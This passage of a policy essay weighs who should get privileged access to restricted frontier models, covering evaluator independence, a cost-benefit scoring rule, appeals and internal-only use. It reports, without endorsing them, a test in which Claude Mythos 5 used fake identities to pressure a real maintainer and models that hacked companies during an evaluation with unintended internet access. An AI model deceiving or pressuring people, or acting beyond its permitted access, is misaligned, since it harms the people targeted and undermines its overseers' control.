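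The terms have improved since the earlier reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it made no redactions. Under the arrangement it announced that month, it can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access to internal tools, but the company can still require some redactions. METR took no payment for the November assessment but accepted free tokens to do the work.

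Gyges is right that METR can't restrain Anthropic as a bank supervisor can restrain a bank. But an evaluator without power over a company can still learn things the public didn't know, and METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. A legal right of access would make such evaluations less fragile, for AISI as well as METR.

Redaction does more direct damage, because it reduces what the public learns. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and other companies can copy what works. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators and notice if a company had hired friendly ones. Six weeks after that piece appeared, METR, where Cotra works, published an assessment whose most informative evidence was mostly missing.

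Anthropic said those redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a serious reason, because faster rivals would also shorten defenders' head start, but it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, so readers can at least see where they have to trust its judgement. A second evaluator with the same records could test that judgement without publishing any secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and to subpoena Anthropic if necessary.

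Anthropic also chooses whom to invite. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The company wants evaluators who hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially. Those rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator may still soften its criticism to be invited back. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

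Secrecy about access makes this harder to detect. Some participants in the discussion of equal access thought evaluators should not reveal special access, because other organisations would pester the developer for the same. Others replied that a developer can easily refuse, and that evaluators who can't discuss their access can't complain publicly when a developer withholds something they need.

### Matching access to the risk

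Attackers also target evaluators. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) explained in February that its staff use codenames for unreleased models and share details only with the researchers directly involved. Testing can cause problems too. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

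Adding a few evaluators barely changes the chance of a leak. If each recipient has a one in a thousand risk of leaking, the invented figure used earlier, adding three evaluators to 200 organisations raises the overall chance from 18.1% to 18.4%. The type of access evaluators have matters more, because a developer can cancel a stolen key but can't undo the theft of weights or training methods.

RUSI therefore matches six types of access, from sending a model questions to using the developer's computing systems, against seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. For each risk, it proposes controls and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project. RUSI left out government testers and open models, but its main principles, to give each evaluator only the access a task needs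 and to end it on time, would suit government testers too.

Under that approach, evaluators get the access their question requires. Someone checking whether Anthropic counted its survey answers correctly needs only the answers, not the model. Someone testing an ability that a filter blocks needs a version of the model without that filter, which can stay on the developer's servers. A researcher who wants to know what further training would bring out could send the training data to a service the developer runs, without holding the weights. Research on a model's internal workings is harder to do remotely, so a developer may have to either let researchers work in a secure room on its premises or go without the answer.

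## Who should receive privileged access

RUSI's principle of giving evaluators only the access a task needs doesn't help a developer choose between a browser maker and a water utility that want the same model for the same purpose. For that choice, a developer can adapt the test of marginal benefit. It takes the restriction as given and works out what would change if one more organisation had the model. An applicant's score is then

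*H* × *p* × *g* − *R*.

*H* is the harm that fixing every serious flaw within the applicant's reach would prevent, including harm to everyone who relies on the applicant's software or services. *p* is the chance that, once the applicant finds a flaw, a fix reaches users before attackers have an equally capable model. *g* is the gain over public models, meaning the share of the serious flaws within reach that the restricted model would find minus the share that the best public model would find. *R* is the expected harm if the applicant misuses the model or lets it leak.

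### Four applicants

In this invented example, harm is measured in millions of dollars. A leak would cause $5 billion of harm, so an applicant with a 0.2% chance of leaking the model has an *R* of 10.

| Applicant | *H* | *p* | *g* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 10 | 230 |
| Foreign bank | 200 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 10 | 26 |
| Volunteer maintainer | 500 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
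| Water utility | 400 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 20 | −14 |
| Water utility with staff and tools | 400 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 10 | 62 |

Of a browser maker, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software package, and a water utility, the browser maker has by far the strongest case for privileged access, because its patches protect a great many people and it has engineers to write them. The volunteer comes second, because the package is part of many other products but one person can't fix many flaws in time. The utility comes last. An attack could cut off a city's water, but nobody on its staff can run the model or change the control software, so the expected harm of giving it only the model would exceed the expected benefit.

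If the utility also got two engineers and a tool built for its equipment, the chance of a fix would rise to 60%, and the risk of a leak would halve because only the engineers could log in. The utility would move from last place to second. The same engineers might help the maintainer even more, since its score would rise from 20 to 145 if they raised the chance of a fix to 60%.

The utility could get most of the benefit from the public model. If the public model finds 40% of the utility's flaws and the restricted one finds 70%, engineers using the public model would prevent 400 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 96 units of harm. The restricted model would prevent another 72, or 62 after subtracting the 10 for the risk of a leak.

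Any score above zero justifies access, so applicants need ranking only when something is scarce, such as credits, engineers or the time of the staff who check applicants. Careful vetting matters most for applicants with a small expected benefit. The browser maker would be worth including even with a 4.8% chance of a leak, but the maintainer would be worth including only if that chance were no higher than 0.5%.

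The gain over public models, *g*, is the hardest number to estimate. If a public model misses 60% of the flaws in an applicant's software, and the privileged model cuts those misses by 42%, the reduction XBOW measured in its own test, then *g* is about 0.25. But this counts flaws found, so it overstates the gain for a maintainer who is already behind on fixing them.

### What other rules would choose

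Developers and governments already use simpler rules, and critics have proposed others.

| Choosing by | Who does well among the four | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial relationship | The bank and the browser maker | Harm to people who aren't customers |
| Size | The bank and the browser maker | Small packages that many products use |
| Reach through shared software | The browser maker and the maintainer | Damage from an attack on a single site |
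| Severity of consequences | The water utility | Whether the applicant can fix anything |
| First come, first served | Whoever has staff to watch for announcements | Harm, ability and risk |
| Equal treatment of competitors | The bank, if a rival bank has access | Whether another bank adds any fixes |
| Nationality | All except the bank | Harm that crosses borders |

Reach and severity together give a fair estimate of *H*, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to start by choosing partners according to how much damage an attack on their code could do. Neither helps to estimate *p*, which OpenAI's application covers better. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, reviewers may ask organisations about their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. Organisations that are already good at security will have better answers, so a developer that relies on those answers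 will tend to turn away utilities.

A paid account can help a developer check who someone is, but it is a poor sign of how much good that person would do. In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user who had passed OpenAI's checks wrote that the company removed their access in July 2026 only because their account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The user's identity and purpose had not changed. Requiring a paid plan could also exclude volunteer software maintainers, who might well let a subscription lapse.

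The case for treating competitors equally is stronger. In a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, four employees of the cable company Comcast warn that giving a model to only some firms in a sector, on ambiguous criteria, can give them a commercial advantage. JPMorgan got Mythos Preview at launch, and Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, told journalists that "everyone is trying to gain access", though he thought it right to limit access for now (teiss' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*).

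But admitting every rival can be wasteful. Suppose five similar banks use the same payment software, and the first has already searched it for flaws. The other four can find new flaws only in their own code. If that lowers each one's *H* from 200 to 50, its score is 50 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 10 = −1. Giving the model to the company that writes the payment software would protect all five banks without favouring any of them.

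Nationality changes the result if officials give less weight to harm abroad. If only a fifth of the harm from an attack on the foreign bank would fall on Americans, a US official who ignored the rest would use an *H* of 40, and the bank's score would drop from 26 to about −3. An official might have a better reason to treat some foreign applicants differently if their governments can force them to hand over their logins, which raises the risk of a leak. That risk varies from country to country, so it belongs in *R* and doesn't support a general preference for domestic firms.

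### Triage, translation and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Their programme would decide who needs help first (triage), turn a model into tools that an organisation can run (translation), and get those tools installed (distribution).

They suggest that officials start either with cloud companies and security providers that already serve many customers, or with energy, water, transport and communications, where failures would have serious consequences. They consider the usual US definition of critical infrastructure too broad, since it includes shopping malls, and recommend using a federal list of vital functions, such as supplying water. They also want officials to consider how long recovery would take, since a well-protected power grid might be restored in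 hours, but repairing a damaged water plant could take days. They would also include shared software that many sectors depend on and, if there is capacity left, hardware, because people keep flawed chips in service for decades.

Translation and distribution would raise *p*. National laboratories could build digital copies of industrial control systems, where engineers could test defensive tools without risking a real plant. One US health research programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon would then pay for engineers to work inside utilities and hospitals, perhaps through a national service scheme. They argue that security companies have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers. These organisations have survived, they argue, partly because there were too few human attackers to target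 them, but cheap AI attacks could end that protection.

The proposal fits the utility's score well, since staff and tools moved the utility from last to second. A government could start the programme with public models, so it shouldn't wait for a developer to approve each site.

### A federal programme

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo for IAPS, set out what the US government should do itself. They recommend three initiatives:

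1. A federal strategy for access, in which officials identify the most important security missions and negotiate with developers for the models those missions need.
2. A search for flaws in software that the government wrote for its own use, and AI checks on new government code.
3. Standards and tools for automated defence, including regular automated penetration tests of federal networks.

The second initiative fills a clear gap. Only the government can repair its own software, so if a Glasswing partner searched that software, *p* would be close to zero unless an agency acted on the findings. The agency needs either access to the model or a contractor with access.

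The memo also covers operators, such as hospitals and power plants, that have to run all day and can't install every patch without disruption. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want tools that identify the flaws attackers are likely to use and suggest another protection when a patch isn't practical. The scoring rule should count such a protection as a fix.

They doubt that the strongest model is always the right one to hand out, because they estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Suppose a small model finds only 20% of a utility's flaws, while the restricted one finds 70%. For the same running cost, officials could protect one utility with the restricted model and prevent 400 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 168 units of harm, or protect 25 with the small model and prevent 25 × 400 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1,200. Preventing 1,200 units requires engineers for all 25 utilities. If there are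 engineers for only one, the restricted model is worth its higher price.

### Five questions for a public framework

Aspen Digital's paper is more about procedure. The four Comcast employees compare early access to a model with the disclosure of software flaws. In the early years of computer security, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, and companies denied them or treated the researchers as attackers. Coordinating bodies and standards later gave both sides predictable rules, with time for the company to prepare a fix and some legal protection for the researcher. The paper proposes similar rules for access to AI models, built around five questions:

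1. Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
2. What must participants do in return, such as protecting the model and sharing what they learn?
3. In what order do organisations get access, and how does the group grow?
4. Who brings the companies and agencies together?
5. Who defines misuse and its consequences, and who enforces the rules?

The paper proposes that eligibility should depend on how much harm would follow from disrupting an organisation, or on whether its technology could produce especially useful findings. It argues that existing US advisory bodies could handle the coordination, so a new licensing system is unnecessary. It adds that finding flaws faster means paying for repairs sooner, and that governments may have to share the cost.

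Comcast runs communications networks and would probably qualify under these criteria, so its employees have an interest in a system that favours infrastructure operators. That doesn't make the questions wrong. But a scheme's designers could answer all five and still give rejected applicants no way to appeal, never lift the restriction, and keep the results private.

### The company as the most privileged user

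A developer's own staff have more access than any partner. They use each model first, and they also use models that nobody else ever gets. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one of these, which it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out with some independence, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

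Model 2 was a smaller advance over Mythos 5 than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6. Anthropic's risk report, as quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, describes Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its lead on a combined index of abilities equalled only about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The gain over models that outsiders could use was therefore largest in AI research, which speeds up the development of the next model.

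Internal use also carries risks for outsiders, so a developer can't assume that its own *R* is zero. House members wrote to Amodei in August about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight Letter to Anthropic Regarding Security Incidents* (2026)). Mowshowitz notes that the models were in an evaluation that had unintended internet access, and that Anthropic noticed only after a large review of past runs. A few contractors also got unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, though Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate failure in which contractors' traffic lacked a safeguard for eleven months.

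### Does internal-only use pass the same test?

In its risk report, Anthropic argues that the benefits of its continued AI development outweigh the downsides. It lists Project Glasswing, support for some safety laws and the publication of its own failures among the benefits. Mowshowitz replies that the company obviously can't be objective about this. These benefits are also the wrong basis for judging Model 2, because Anthropic could have run Glasswing and published its failures without that model. The case for Model 2 depends on how much more good staff did with it than they would have done with Mythos 5, and on how much risk it added.

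The answer probably depends on the task. If staff use an internal model to find weaknesses in the systems that monitor other models, the benefit could be large, and they can fix what they find. If they use it to build a stronger model, much of the benefit goes to Anthropic, and rivals who imitate its models or pick up its methods also move faster. If this brings an equally capable open-weight model a month closer, open-source maintainers would have time for about 100 fewer patches before its release, at their recent rate. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of Model 2's use that would let outsiders weigh these two uses against each other.

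Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the strongest internal models had been hard to control in tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

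The spokesperson's point depends on whether the greater danger is that criminals will misuse a model or that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes. Restricting the model to internal use keeps it from most criminals, though outside defenders can't use it either. But if the model acts against its developer, inside the company may be the worst possible place for it, close to the company's code, its training data and the weights of other models.

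On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

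Pausing only the general release widens the gap between the company and everyone else, because staff can keep using models the public can't get. The 14-day wait narrows it a little. If public models trail internal ones by three to six months, as *Model access for third-parties* assumes, two weeks is about 8% to 15% of that lag. The wait applies only to capabilities research, which is sensible because the case for internal use is weakest there.

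In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and a halt would delay the benefits. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. If he is right, a two-week wait won't make internal use safe, even if it improves fairness.

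If the model is safe enough for anyone to use, Anthropic could get more from those 14 days by giving outside defenders and evaluators access at the start. A browser maker with a high score would then start work before Anthropic's own capabilities team. Internal teams could also apply for access as partners do, by stating the task, the gain over the best released model, the risk and a review date. Judging by the public record, using an internal model to improve safeguards may well pass the test, but no one has shown that using one to speed up work on the next model would.

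### Do published criteria help impostors?

Applicants can't prepare for a check or dispute its result without knowing the criteria. But an impostor who knows the criteria could invent whatever history or paperwork the developer wants. OpenAI keeps some of its checks private. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user wrote that their application failed before the identity check began, and that support staff could neither override the result nor share the criteria.

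A developer can publish its eligibility criteria for organisations without publishing how it detects fraud. For example, it can say that it accepts utilities serving more than a certain number of people without revealing which login patterns it considers suspicious. It should also choose criteria that are hard to fake. A criminal can write a convincing description of defensive work in an afternoon but can't easily acquire a water system or ten years of contributions to a software package.

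Publishing the criteria for access would still help some impostors. Suppose that 980 honest defenders and 20 impostors apply. With secret criteria, 70% of the defenders and 10% of the impostors get in. With published criteria, applicants know what evidence to submit or fake, so the shares rise to 90% and 20%. Publication therefore lets in 196 more defenders and two more impostors. It is worthwhile as long as the average impostor does less than 98 times as much harm as the average defender does good.

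That condition is easy to meet for a tier that mostly reduces refusals in code review. It may not be met for a tier that allows exploit development, where one impostor could do enormous damage. Developers therefore have good reason to keep more of the process secret in the most permissive tiers, but little reason to do so for everyone.

### Appeals

Automated checks make mistakes, and some applicants have had no way to correct them. A user in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff saying that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that they couldn't explain individual results. Meanwhile, the website kept telling the user to try again. A few forum posts don't show how often the system rejects honest applicants in this way.

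An appeal needs a reason for the refusal, a deadline and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision. Without a deadline, a developer can refuse someone by never answering. When the reason is secret intelligence, the applicant can't see it, but an independent reviewer with security clearance could check that it exists and concerns the right organisation. This would also make it harder for officials to punish a critic by denying access and claiming that the reason is classified.

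Published eligibility rules don't guarantee access if the people applying them have wide discretion. Custodia, a bank in Wyoming, applied for an account with the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. According to an opinion of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Reserve Bank agreed that Custodia was legally eligible but refused because it thought Custodia's focus on cryptocurrency created undue risk. Unlike Custodia, an organisation that Anthropic or the government turns away may not learn the reason or be able to challenge it in court.

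### An end date for each restriction

As public models catch up, *g* falls towards zero. The harm from a leak falls too, because the leaked model gives attackers fewer new capabilities.

A developer could therefore lift a restriction when an open-weight model matches the restricted one on agreed tests of exploit building. This ties the restriction to the danger, but people can argue for months about whether two models are equal. A fixed date is clearer but may come too early or too late. A good rule would combine the two. The restriction would expire after, say, six months unless the developer published evidence that attackers still lacked an equal model, and it would end sooner if an open-weight model matched the restricted one before then.

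Each new model needs its own date for ending restricted access. Otherwise the same partners move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 and stay permanently ahead, even though each restriction looks temporary. Partners' places should also expire. If an organisation has had a model for six months and fixed nothing, it has shown that its *p* is low, and the developer should offer it help or give its place to someone else.

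### Reporting what recipients fixed

A developer can't improve its choice of recipients without knowing the results of giving them access. For each type of recipient, it should publish the number of flaws found, confirmed and fixed, how many users installed the fixes, and any misuse or leaks. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the approximately 150 organisations it added in June. There is a case for withholding names, since attackers could use them to decide whose accounts to target. Publishing only totals for hospitals, utilities and software makers would reveal much less.

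A waiting list could show what the restricted model added, which even complete totals would not. Many applicants will have scores as close as those of the bank and the maintainer, whose order would reverse with small changes to the invented numbers. If a developer can admit only half of such a group at first, it could choose that half by lot and give the other half the best public model, with the same credits and technical help. Comparing the two groups' fixes after two months would measure the model effect on real software. The applicants who had to wait would lose little, because the developer couldn't have admitted everyone at once.
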